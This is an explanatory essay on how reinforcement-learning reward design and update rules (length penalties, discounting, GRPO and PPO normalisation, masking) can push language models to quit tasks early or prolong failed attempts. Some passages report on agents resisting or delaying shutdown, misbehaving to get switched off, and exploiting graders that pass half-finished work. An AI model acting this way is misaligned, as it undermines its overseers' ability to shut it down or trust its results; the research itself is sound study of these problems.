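# Does reinforcement learning pay language models to stop early?

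## When stopping is an action and what it earns

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, giving the result a numerical score (the reward), and making well-scored behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after the models have learned to predict text and imitate worked examples. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates its first large-scale use on these models to InstructGPT in 2022, where the reward came from human judgements of whole answers. DeepSeek-R1 later showed that rewards a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct, can substantially improve a model's reasoning.

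A model trained this way also controls when it stops. It can end an answer after a line or after thirty pages, and a coding agent can submit a fix before or after it runs the tests. If training rewards early endings more than late ones, early endings become more common, whether or not the work is done. In an old example from reinforcement learning, an agent loses a little reward at every step and ends its episode in a bad state because continuing would lose it more reward. Whether the rewards now used on language models contain anything like that per-step penalty depends on a few quantities, most of which fit into one inequality.

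### How a run ends

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampler draws one. The mapping from text to probabilities is the model's policy. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which ends the output when it is drawn. Every draw in a run (one complete attempt at a task) therefore determines whether the run stops or continues. In a run of 1,000 tokens, 999 draws could have ended the run but didn't.

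Small changes in the probability of the end-of-sequence token have a large effect on response length. If that probability were the same at every position, a chance of 1 in 1,000 would give responses of 1,000 tokens on average, and a chance of 2 in 1,000 would give 500. Real models put most of the probability where an answer could plausibly end, so training has the most influence on length at those positions. Yang and colleagues point out that in classical reinforcement learning, the environment typically ends the episode when the agent reaches a goal, fails, or runs out of steps. For a language model, the policy itself determines the length of the episode, which then affects training.

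*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool-using agent's run as an alternation of assistant turns and observations. A search query or tool call returns a result, which joins the text the model sees next. A final response returns nothing because the run is over. In this setting, the end-of-sequence token usually ends only a turn. The run ends with a turn that contains a final answer or, in many coding setups, a call to a submit tool. Here, "stop action" means anything the model chooses to do that ends a run, and "quitting" means taking the stop action while the task is unfinished. Quitting is not always a mistake, since it includes dropping an impossible task as well as giving up one test short of success.

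A run can also end without a stop action. Training systems cap the number of tokens or turns a run may use and cut off any run that reaches the cap. The update adjusts the probabilities of tokens the model produced, and a run that hits the cap contains no submit call or final answer whose probability could rise or fall. A low score for that run makes its tokens less likely, which can make stopping more likely only indirectly, because some of the probability taken from continuing can go to the stop action. Such a run often has nothing to grade either, so its score is a design choice.

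### What a run earns

Most training of this kind uses an outcome-only reward, a single score for the result with no bonuses or penalties along the way. Ren and colleagues assign this reward to the last assistant token of the run and zero to every earlier token.

The return from a given point is the sum of the rewards that follow, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

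G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1, so the return is the final score, whatever the length. A smaller γ would favor short runs even without an explicit length penalty. At γ = 0.999, a success worth 1 counts for about 0.37 if it arrives at token 1,000 and about 0.14 if it arrives at token 2,000. The preference reverses for negative scores, because discounting makes a failure count less the later it arrives.

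Training also needs the advantage of each action, which is the expected return after taking that action minus the expected return from the same point under the current policy. Advantages average to zero over the actions the policy takes, so stopping can gain probability only if its expected return is higher than the policy's average at that point. For example, stopping with an expected return of zero has a positive advantage if continuing has a negative expected return.

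Nobody knows the exact advantage, so every algorithm estimates it. Some train a second network, a critic, to predict returns. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeek-Math model, does without one. It samples several runs on the same prompt and compares them with each other. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the calculation for a reward of 1 when a checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. For run i in a group of G runs,

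Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Take four runs at a coding task. One works for a long time and passes the tests. Two work just as long and fail. One submits a half-written patch after two turns and fails. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful run gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The exact numbers depend on a convention that, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, affects the estimate: dividing by G − 1 instead of G inside the standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5. If all four runs had failed, every reward would equal the mean and no run would receive any push. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor so that the computer does not divide by zero.)

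The early submission received the same advantage, −0.58, as the two long failures. GRPO also gives every token in a run the same advantage when the reward depends only on the outcome, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. In the successful run, the final submit call and every mistake the model recovered from therefore receive +1.73.

Ren and colleagues examined 2,048 runs of one search agent, about eight turns each, and found that a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions within a run came from differences between turns rather than within them. A critic can therefore in principle give a premature submit call a low advantage of its own, whereas plain GRPO has to learn to avoid such calls by comparing whole runs.

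### Agents that left early

In the classical case, an agent stands in a corridor, one step from a bad exit worth −1 and six steps from a goal worth +1. Each step before the episode ends subtracts a fixed amount c, called a living penalty, so walking to the goal earns 1 − 6c and taking the bad exit earns −1 − c. At c = 0.1, the goal earns 0.4 and the bad exit −1.1. At c = 0.4, both earn −1.4. At c = 0.5, the goal earns −2 and the bad exit −1.5, so an agent that maximises its return takes the bad exit. Between c = 1/6 and c = 0.4, the goal's return is negative but still higher than the bad exit's. A negative return is therefore not enough to cause an early exit, because exiting must also lose less than continuing to the goal.

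The textbook version is a grid of four columns and three rows, in the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* of the third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Two squares are exits, worth +1 and −1. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. Russell and Norvig vary only the reward for every other square. At −0.04 per step, the best policy takes the long way round from a square near the bad exit. Between −0.0850 and −0.4278, it takes the shortcut and risks slipping into the −1 square. The chapter reports that at −1.6284 or below, the agent heads for the nearest exit even when that exit is worth −1, though working through the grid by hand gives a threshold nearer −1.65. If the reward is positive, the agent avoids both exits and collects reward forever.

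The same chapter shows how a deadline changes the best route. With three steps left, an agent starting near the bad exit must head straight for the goal to have any chance of reaching it, but with a hundred steps left it has time for the safe detour. A cap on a language model's run is also a deadline, so Ren and colleagues count any remaining token or turn budget as part of the situation in which the policy acts.

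In those examples the designer chose the living penalty, but it can also arise by accident, as Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. They studied adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns a reward at each step for passing as the expert. The algorithms they studied implicitly counted all reward after the end of an episode as zero. This is harmless only if the rewards during the episode can be positive or negative as the task requires.

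If the reward formula produces only positive values, an agent can gain by prolonging the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert takes two steps, worth 0.3 and 0.477 under a fully trained classifier. An agent that steps forward, steps back for nothing, and then repeats the expert's route collects the 0.3 twice. At γ = 0.99 the loop earns about 1.06 and the expert's route about 0.77, so the agent does better by looping than by copying the expert. With a formula that produces only negative rewards, each step lowers the total until the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues also describe a milder form, where the reward can take both signs but tends to be negative early in training, because the classifier easily spots an untrained agent. Agents in that position commonly learned to finish their episodes early to avoid further penalty. The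 paper addresses this by learning a value for the state after the end, so that ending no longer scores zero by default.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. It also describes a problem with that remedy that applies to language models. Some tasks can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task. Learning a value for "the end" does not handle these tasks, which can make learning worse. A submit tool is this kind of ending, since the model uses the same call to hand in finished and unfinished work.

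Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a version of the rule for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. They define death as receiving no further observations and taking no further actions, and show that for such an agent this is equivalent to entering a permanent state with reward 0. An action that leads to certain death therefore has value 0. If all rewards are negative, every other action has a value below 0, so the agent takes the fatal one. If rewards are non-negative and some available action has a value other than 0, that action has a higher value than dying, so the agent avoids certain death. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] thus turns an agent that avoids certain death into one that seeks it. Adding a constant to every reward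 normally leaves behaviour unchanged, but here the reward after death stays at 0 while all the others shift. They warn that real systems may behave differently from the incomputable agents in their theorems.

The rule about signs needs some care when applied to language models. Subtracting 1 from the final score of every run in a GRPO group changes nothing, because the mean also falls by 1. A reward of −1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones therefore trains the same policy as 0 and 1. Subtracting 0.001 per token does have an effect, because longer runs lose more than shorter ones and that difference remains after the mean is subtracted. For a language model, the features to look for are a total reward that depends on the length of the run, or a different score for quitting than for failing.

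### The break-even inequality

Suppose a model is partway through a task and compares stopping now with working to the end. Let p be the chance that more work succeeds, R the reward for success, F the score for failing after trying, c the cost per step, n the number of steps still needed, and Q the score for quitting now. Continuing pays when

pR + (1 − p)F − cn > Q

Costs already paid appear on both sides and cancel. The corridor is the special case with p = 1, R = 1, n = 6 and Q = −1 − c. Solving for p gives the break-even probability, the chance of success below which stopping now scores better:

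p* = (Q + cn − F) ÷ (R − F)

With R = 1 and F = Q = 0, this reduces to p* = cn. If the penalty is 0.0001 per token and the task needs another 5,000 tokens, the break-even probability is 0.5, so a model with a 30% chance of solving the task scores better on average by giving up. With no penalty, p* is 0, and the model scores better on average by continuing if it has any chance of success. Since p is the model's own chance of success, the same reward can favour quitting at the start of training, when the model is weak, and continuing later.

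Different training setups change different terms. In the table, R is 1, c, F and Q are 0 unless a row changes them, and unfinished work is worth nothing when the model submits it.

| Training setup | Term it changes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only reward | None | 0 |
| Living penalty, or a length penalty that every run pays | c rises above 0 | cn |
| Length penalty that only correct runs pay | R shrinks as the run grows | 0, as long as R stays positive |
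| Discount factor below 1 | R shrinks to γⁿR | 0 |
| Wrong answers score −1, declining to answer scores 0 | F falls to −1 | 0.5 |
| Partial credit q for unfinished work, lost if a longer attempt fails | Q rises to q | q |
| Penalty k for hitting the cap, where all failures hit it | F falls to −k | k ÷ (1 + k) |

Of the two kinds of length penalty, only the one applied to every run can make giving up on a hard problem score higher than continuing when unfinished work gets no reward. Partial credit doesn't favor stopping if a failed attempt keeps the credit it had accumulated, because F then rises along with Q and the break-even probability returns to 0.

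The table's assumption about unfinished work often fails, because an early answer may be a guess with some chance g of being right. Q is then g, even under an outcome-only reward. Continuing is better if it raises the chance of a correct answer above g by more than the reward lost to the extra steps. A shrinking R also matters more here. With a discount, a guess that is right 40% of the time now can be worth more than a careful answer that is right 60% of the time a thousand tokens later.

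The inequality also treats continuing as a commitment to all n steps, which understates its value, since a model that continues can still stop later. Suppose success is worth 1, the task needs ten more steps with a penalty of 0.04 each, and the chance that it is solvable is 0.3. Committing to all ten steps has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which is worse than the 0 from quitting. But suppose the first step shows for certain whether the task is solvable. Taking that step, then quitting if the task isn't solvable, has an expected reward of −0.04 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.36), or about +0.15, which is better than quitting immediately.

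Training raises the probability of the stop action in the kinds of situation where runs that stopped scored above the baseline, so the model doesn't need to calculate p. The inequality describes when training makes stopping more likely, provided that the update reflects the scores faithfully.

### Reward, estimate and selection

That proviso is why a setup can favour quitting in three ways, and fixing one leaves the others in place.

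The reward itself can favour stopping early. The inequality then fails for tasks that deserve more work, and even an ideal learner with unlimited runs would learn to quit on them. Better algorithms would only learn this faster, so fixing the problem requires changing c, F, Q or R.

Even when the reward is neutral, the way the algorithm estimates the update can also bias the model towards or away from stopping, and this bias can't be seen in the reward function. The version of GRPO in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) divides each run's contribution by its length. Suppose two failed runs both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token gets −0.0058 in the short run and −0.00058 in the long one, so the short run is discouraged ten times as strongly per token. Short successful runs are likewise encouraged more strongly per token than long ones. *OR Else*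 credits Dr. GRPO, a corrected variant, with identifying an optimisation bias that can favour longer responses.

Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a different distortion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it gives extra weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If one run in sixteen succeeds, the division raises that run's advantage from 0.94 to 3.87, but if eight succeed, it raises each one's advantage only from 0.5 to 1. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division, but this would put less weight on questions that a model almost always fails. On hard tasks, the rare successes may be the only evidence that persisting can lead to a reward.

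In a group of four, the one run that stopped early may guess right by luck and receive +1.73 for every token, including its stop action. Such luck averages out over many groups, but the bias from dividing by length does not, because it pushes in the same direction every time.

Finally, the designers choose which runs to keep for training. Masking a run means leaving it out of the update, so it is neither rewarded nor punished. If the training system in the four-run coding example treats the half-written patch as an invalid submission and drops it, the remaining rewards are 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The success now gets +1.41 and the two long failures get −0.71 each, while the run that quit gets nothing. Quitting and failing both still score 0, but only the long failures lose probability. A filter that dropped runs that hit the cap would spare those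 runs instead, and training would then favour carrying on.

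## The view that outcome-only reward gives no reason to quit

Suppose a training system scores success at 1 and anything else at 0, with no discount and no penalty for length. A model that quits scores 0. A model that continues succeeds with probability p, so it scores p on average. Since p can't be negative, quitting never scores higher on average than continuing. In decision theory terms, continuing weakly dominates quitting, because it does at least as well however the task turns out and better whenever the extra work succeeds.

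The argument requires very little information about the task. Continuing beats quitting whether the chance of success is 90% or 0.1%, so nobody has to estimate p. The amount of work left doesn't matter either, because steps carry no penalty. The corridor agent took the bad exit because every further step reduced its reward. The model doesn't even have to continue well, since a clumsy attempt can't score below 0, and after one more step it can still quit for the same 0.

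Training frameworks for language models rarely discount, so whether the argument applies depends mostly on the developer's choice of reward.

Negative scores don't change the result as long as quitting counts as a failure. If success scores +1, every failure scores −1, and continuing succeeds with probability p, then continuing scores 2p − 1 on average. Quitting always scores −1, so the average for continuing is higher by 2p. At a 10% chance of success, continuing averages −0.8. For any success score R and failure score F, the difference is p(R − F).

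If a run without an answer scores 0 instead, the break-even probability rises to 0.5. A developer could set this score by accident, for instance with a grader that skips empty submissions and leaves their score at a default of 0.

### Stopping with an answer

A model that has already reached an answer faces a different choice. Suppose its current answer is right with probability a, and more reasoning would correct a wrong answer with probability f and spoil a right one with probability s. Continuing raises the expected score only if

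(1 − a)f > as

If a = 0.7, f = 0.2 and s = 0.1, more reasoning would gain 6 percentage points of accuracy and lose 7, a net loss of 1 point. An outcome-only reward therefore correctly favours answering now.

Outcome-only reward also gives no reason to be brief, since the same answer earns the same score after 500 tokens of reasoning or 50,000. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) adds a reason by giving correct answers a length reward that is larger for shorter reasoning. During training, the researchers also cut some reasoning chains short and had the model complete them, so it can earn reward for answering from a shorter chain. A model that learns to stop when more reasoning wouldn't change its answer hasn't quit too early. Short answers are therefore poor evidence of quitting unless someone also checks whether more reasoning would have improved them.

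The dominance argument assumes that unfinished work earns 0. That assumption is false when a grader checks only part of the work and passes a half-finished patch.

### Giving up before and after training

The most direct measurement comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday digital tasks for simulated users. The agent writes Python code that calls the programming interfaces (APIs) of nine applications, and unit tests then inspect the state in which it leaves them. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model there and looked at what it did after an API call failed. Their measure of giving up is the share of failed calls that the agent never successfully retried:

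| Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Development tasks | 0.23 | 0.076 |
| Training tasks | 0.29 | 0.041 |

The share fell by a factor of three on the development tasks, which are separate from the training tasks, and by a factor of seven on the training tasks. Some of the larger drop may come from familiarity with the training tasks.

The measure is about dropping a step rather than ending the run, and an agent that abandons one call may still finish the task another way. It also counts only successful retries, so an agent that became better at repairing its calls would look more persistent even if it retried no more often. Finally, comparing the same model before and after training can't separate the effect of the reward from that of practice with the APIs.

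The reward also differed slightly from the one in the dominance argument. Chen and colleagues rewarded each run according to the fraction of unit tests it passed, and they counted runs of more than 40 interactions as failures. A run could therefore earn credit for unfinished work and lose it by going past the limit, which gave some reason to stop early that a pure 1-or-0 reward lacks. Giving up still became less frequent. This is modest evidence for the view, though Chen and colleagues also left out of training AppWorld's hardest tasks, on which models would be most likely to quit.

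### Where the long runs come from

In *Explore More, Drift Less* (September 2026), Pu, Li and colleagues think it was a mistake to leave those tasks out. They respond to a common belief that outcome-only training soon hits a ceiling on long tasks, at least for small open models. They attribute the ceiling to the way researchers train. Researchers shorten horizons, filter out hard tasks and use few runs per task, and each of these choices removes complete runs in which the model makes a mistake, notices it and recovers.

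A model learns to persist only from runs in which persistence worked, and a training set of easy tasks with a tight turn limit contains few of those. Quitting would still never earn more reward than continuing, but the model would have little chance to learn to persist.

Their own training setup stays close to the conditions of the dominance argument. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, attempted 90 AppWorld tasks, including the hardest, 32 times each before every update. A run earned 1 if it passed all the unit tests and 0 otherwise, and a run that looped until it hit the turn limit also earned 0. Training excluded only the runs that the servers flagged as failing because of a server fault. Each run could use up to 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens, with no separate token limit per turn. The update gave every token the same weight regardless of the length of its run, and a small penalty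 kept the model close to its starting point.

After 90 updates, the success rate on the standard test tasks had risen from 22.8% to 79.5% with 50 turns per task. With 100 turns and a longer context at test time, the untrained model reached 32.4% and the trained one 83.2%, so training added more than 50 points in both settings. The extra turns and context added less than 10 points to either model. Even with them, the untrained model was 47 points behind the trained model with 50 turns.

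Pu and colleagues then changed one setting at a time and trained again. Leaving out the hardest tasks lowered the score by 6.0 points. Averaging the loss within each run first, which gives the tokens of long runs less weight, lowered it by 5.4. Both results fit the claim that the model needs long, difficult runs to learn from. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed lowered the score by only 1.8 points, a result they treat as suggestive because each variant was trained only once. Among the changes linked to exploration, cutting the attempts per task from 32 to 8 caused the largest drop, 16.4 points. That change also cut the total number of runs to a quarter, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from having fewer attempts at each task.

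None of these experiments counts how often the model gave up. A success rate can rise because a model persists more or because it works more skilfully, and the paper doesn't separate the two. Run length wouldn't have shown how often the model quit either. Runs became shorter during training while the reward on the training tasks climbed above 0.99, as one would expect from a model that finishes sooner rather than quits.

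For a second experiment, on repairing real software, the team changed the reward. A wrong patch still scored 0, but a run scored −0.2 if it crashed, timed out or never submitted a usable patch. This makes quitting without a patch worse than submitting a wrong one, but it can also favour submitting early over risking a timeout. Suppose the model has a wrong patch ready, and continuing would lead to success with probability p and otherwise to a timeout. Submitting the patch earns 0 and continuing earns p − 0.2(1 − p) on average, so submitting is better if the chance of success is below one in six. The share of issues the model resolved still rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, so any incentive to submit early didn't prevent a large gain.

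### When success is impossible

Weak dominance allows ties. If p is zero, quitting and trying both earn 0, so the reward favors neither. Any other influence on training, however small, can then determine whether the model learns to quit or to try.

The problem also affects tasks that are possible but very hard, because even a tiny length penalty raises the break-even probability of success above zero. At one millionth per token, another 5,000 tokens of work reduce the reward by 0.005. That is negligible when the model has an even chance of success, but when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the penalty is five times the average reward from that work. A penalty too small to notice in the average score can therefore determine what a model does on its hardest tasks.

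Developers often include such terms for other reasons. One is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If the developer subtracts it from the reward at every token, it has the form

log(probability under the original model ÷ probability under the current model)

multiplied by a small constant. Averaged over the tokens the current model chooses, this quantity can't be positive, so longer runs lose at least as much on average, and more wherever the two models differ. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026), which trains one model to match another, uses a log-ratio of this kind as its entire reward, so the dominance argument doesn't apply there. Stopping isn't free under such a reward either, because the end-of-sequence token has a log-ratio of its own, and a model that stops where the other would almost never stop pays heavily for it. Pu and colleagues put their drift penalty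 in the update rather than in the reward. It then pulls each choice, including the choice to stop, towards the habits of the original model.

Leaving some runs out of training can also create a preference between quitting and carrying on, even when failing either way earns the same reward. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) trains a search agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, but excludes from the update any run that is excessively long or reaches the turn limit. This favours carrying on, because a run that quits with a wrong answer still gets 0, while a run that fails by using up its turns doesn't count.

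If every attempt at a task fails and none of these terms is present, GRPO doesn't update the model on that task, and the model's behaviour depends on what it learned from other tasks. It may well persist, because persistence earned reward on the tasks it could solve. A user might prefer a model that recognises an impossible task and reports it, but rewarding only success doesn't encourage that.

### Training a model to be neutral about length

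On an impossible task, a model that always quits and one that never quits both earn 0, so this tie doesn't make a model neutral between quitting and continuing. Training for neutrality would require a reward that favours it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed one for a different purpose in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They want agents that don't resist shutdown, so they propose training agents to have no preference about when it happens. A preference for early shutdown would also be a problem, because an agent might misbehave on purpose to get itself switched off.

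Their reward is called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent moves through a small grid and collects coins until a timer runs out, and it can press a button that delays the end. It plays the same grid many times in a row. On play number i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier plays in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of available lengths, m is the largest coin value the agent could have collected at the length it chose, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

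The second factor removes the advantage of staying longer. If the short run offers a coin worth 2 and the long run a coin worth 4, the agent earns 1 for collecting either coin, before the first factor applies. The first factor rewards varying the run length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run on its first play earns 0.95 on the second play if it repeats that choice and 1.05 if it switches. If it always chooses the long run, it earns about 0.2 on its 32nd play.

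The agent also mustn't see or remember the lengths it chose before. Otherwise it could vary the length by alternating rather than choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one play, a policy with the highest expected return chooses each length equally often on average and collects as much as possible at whichever length it chooses.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried this on the language model Llama-3.2-3B. Each prompt described a grid and offered five courses of action. The version trained on plain coin values pressed the button and took the larger coin in all 1,000 test prompts. The view that outcome-only reward gives no reason to quit predicts this result when a longer run earns more reward, although the model only had to pick an option and never did the longer work. The version trained with DReST chose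 the best long option in 436 prompts and the best short option in the other 564.

A June 2026 post on the project, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, extends the test to two larger models. Training lowered Qwen3-8B's average probability of choosing a long option from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.789 to 0.502. The post also reports results on prompts where the model could make a later shutdown more likely by giving up some of its score at every possible length. Training roughly halved the average probability of doing so, which for Qwen dropped to 0.30 from 0.62 and for Llama to 0.23 from 0.42. But Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length, so training left it biased against longer runs rather than neutral.

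Using DReST to control when a coding agent stops would be harder. GRPO already provides part of what DReST needs, because it samples many independent runs on the same prompt. But DReST's formula divides by the best score available at each length, and a task that needs twenty turns has a best score of 0 at two turns. Cullen and colleagues avoided dividing by zero by building only grids in which the agent could collect at least one coin at every length.

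Neutrality about length would also be a strange goal for a coding agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that Cullen and colleagues measure performance relative to the length of the run. An agent that takes the coin worth 2 half the time and the coin worth 4 the other half gets the maximum score, though it averages 3 and an agent that always stayed would collect 4. The software equivalent would be an agent that submits the best two-turn patch as often as the best twenty-turn one.

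## The view that training pays models to keep writing

Several researchers think that the common update rules favour continuing over quitting when both earn the same reward. The original version of GRPO divides by response length, and if this has a strong enough effect, a model that can't solve a problem learns to write long failed attempts, the opposite of what the corridor agent learned.

### Dividing by length

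GRPO limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Leaving that limit aside, the update follows the gradient of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ Aᵢ log π(i, t)

G and Aᵢ are the group size and the advantage, as before. Tᵢ is the number of tokens in run i, and π(i, t) is the probability the model gives to token t of that run. The inner sum has Tᵢ terms, each with a weight of Aᵢ/Tᵢ. (The factor 1/G is the same for every run.) In a group of two right and two wrong answers, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1:

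| Answer | Advantage | Push per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 500 tokens | +1 | +0.002 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | +1 | +0.0002 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1 | −0.002 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0002 |

The update therefore favours short answers when they are correct and long answers when they are wrong, by a factor of ten per token in both cases.

This doesn't have to raise the average length. If the four answers start out equally likely and training can adjust the probability of each one separately, right answers get shorter on average, wrong answers get longer, and the overall average stays the same. So the formula supports the claim that wrong answers get longer relative to right ones, but not the broader claim that GRPO makes answers longer.

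*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) traces this bias to particular choices of averaging and normalisation, rather than to rewards that a program can check. So a developer can remove it without changing the reward.

### The stop action in a failing run

Training on a wrong run lowers the probability of everything in it, including every choice to continue. To see how training affects stopping, we have to compare the runs that stopped at a given point with the runs that continued past it.

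Suppose a model has taken a wrong approach to a problem and reaches token 500. In 10 of 100 runs it stops there and fails, and in the other 90 it writes 5,000 tokens and also fails. All 100 runs have an advantage of −1 because other attempts at the same problem used a better approach and succeeded.

The model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. With a 10% chance of stopping, a run that stopped lowers the raw score for stopping by 0.9 times its weight. A run that continued lowers the score for continuing, and also raises the score for stopping by 0.1 times its weight. If each run's weight is 1 divided by its length, the totals are:

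- against stopping: 10 × 0.9 × 1/500 = 0.018
- in favour of stopping: 90 × 0.1 × 1/5,000 = 0.0018

The push against stopping is ten times as strong. If every run had the same weight, both totals would be 9 times that weight and would cancel. Dividing by length therefore favours failing later over failing now. This holds even if the 90 long runs end by hitting a cap, as long as the training system scores them as failures instead of masking them.

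On a route that leads to the right answer whether the model stops or continues, all the signs flip and stopping gains probability. The model can learn to continue failing attempts and stop successful ones only if something in the text so far distinguishes them. If it can't tell them apart, the two kinds of update affect the same choice and partly cancel.

### Longer wrong answers

The length bias became widely known through a dispute about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on and correct its own work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argued that some of the growth could come from dividing by length.

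They tested this with a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens per run, instead of each run's length, and it no longer divides by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition maths questions with each version. A correct final answer got a reward of 1 and anything else got 0.

At first, answers grew longer under both versions as the reward rose. After the gains in reward slowed, answers kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five maths benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO, which fits the prediction from the formula. Liu and colleagues saw a similar difference in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra training on mathematical text. GRPO raised both its accuracy and its answer length, and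 they warn that this combination is easy to mistake for a new ability to reason at length.

Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from removing the division by length. Shorter wrong answers could also mean that the model stopped too early on problems it might have solved with more work. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning performance, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind, but they didn't have the model continue its short wrong answers to see how many would have become correct.

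Answers also grew longer early in training under Dr. GRPO, even without the bias, which suggests that some of the added length was useful.

The bias also predates GRPO. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which dates from 2017, sums over tokens without dividing by the length of the answer, but Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations for language models and found that all five divided by it. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division only changes the scale. Some researchers who had replicated R1-Zero's growing answers with PPO were using these implementations.

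### The argument from PPO

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about PPO in a different way. They argue that negative rewards make answers longer and positive rewards make them shorter.

PPO uses a critic to predict the final score from the text so far. Write V(t) for the prediction just before token t. After each token, PPO computes a surprise, which is any reward received plus the change in the critic's prediction:

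δₜ = rₜ + V(t+1) − V(t)

The advantage of a token is its own surprise plus the later ones, each counted less than the one before:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

A common value of λ is 0.95. Suppose the only reward comes at the end and the critic's prediction barely changes before then. The only large surprise is then the last one, R, which is the final score minus the critic's last prediction. The final token gets R, the token before it gets 0.95R, and the token 100 places before the final one gets about 0.006R. In a long answer, these amounts add up to roughly R/(1 − λ), or 20R.

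If the software then averages over the T tokens of the answer, the average advantage is 20R/T. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is minus this number. For a failure with R = −0.5, the loss is 0.02 at 500 tokens and 0.002 at 5,000, so the longer failure has the lower loss. For a success with R = 1, the loss is −0.04 at 500 tokens and −0.004 at 5,000, so the shorter success has the lower loss.

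Fatemi and colleagues tested the case of negative rewards using four olympiad problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved, however often they sampled it. Every attempt scored −0.5. As the answers grew longer during training, the loss fell.

The growth is real evidence, but the match between length and loss is weaker evidence than it looks. If R is negative and the loss is −20R/T, longer answers will have a lower loss whatever made them longer. The update also takes the sampled answers as fixed and changes the probabilities of their tokens, so it doesn't adjust length directly.

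The theorem also depends on the averaging, the same division that Liu and colleagues found in the PPO software and consider a mistake. Without this division, the sum is about 20R for any long answer, and the loss no longer favours either length.

A version of the argument holds without the averaging. Suppose the critic predicts 0 throughout, and a failing model stops at token 500 and scores −0.5. The stop action gets an advantage of −0.5. If the model instead continues at token 500 and fails at token 5,000, the choice to continue gets an advantage of almost zero, because the −0.5 is multiplied by 0.95 4,500 times. Training then makes stopping at token 500 less likely, although both runs earned the same score.

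This effect lasts only while the critic predicts too high a score. Once it predicts −0.5 for a problem that always scores −0.5, the score matches the prediction and training no longer discourages stopping. Fatemi and colleagues assume that R has the same sign as the final score, so their theorem doesn't cover a critic that predicts a score below −0.5. The sign of the reward matters less than whether the score is above or below the critic's prediction.

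They also dispute the explanation that Liu and colleagues give for GRPO. They point out that as an answer gets longer, the sum over its tokens grows along with the length that divides it. This is true of the answer as a whole, and each answer in the table above has the same total weight. But the stop action is a single token, and extra tokens before it don't increase the push it receives.

Their alternative is a theorem that lowering the probability of the final stop token reduces GRPO's loss in a run with a negative advantage. This is true, but lowering the probability of the choices to continue also reduces the loss. In the 100-run example, the two effects cancel when every run has the same weight, so a negative advantage alone isn't enough to favour longer failures.

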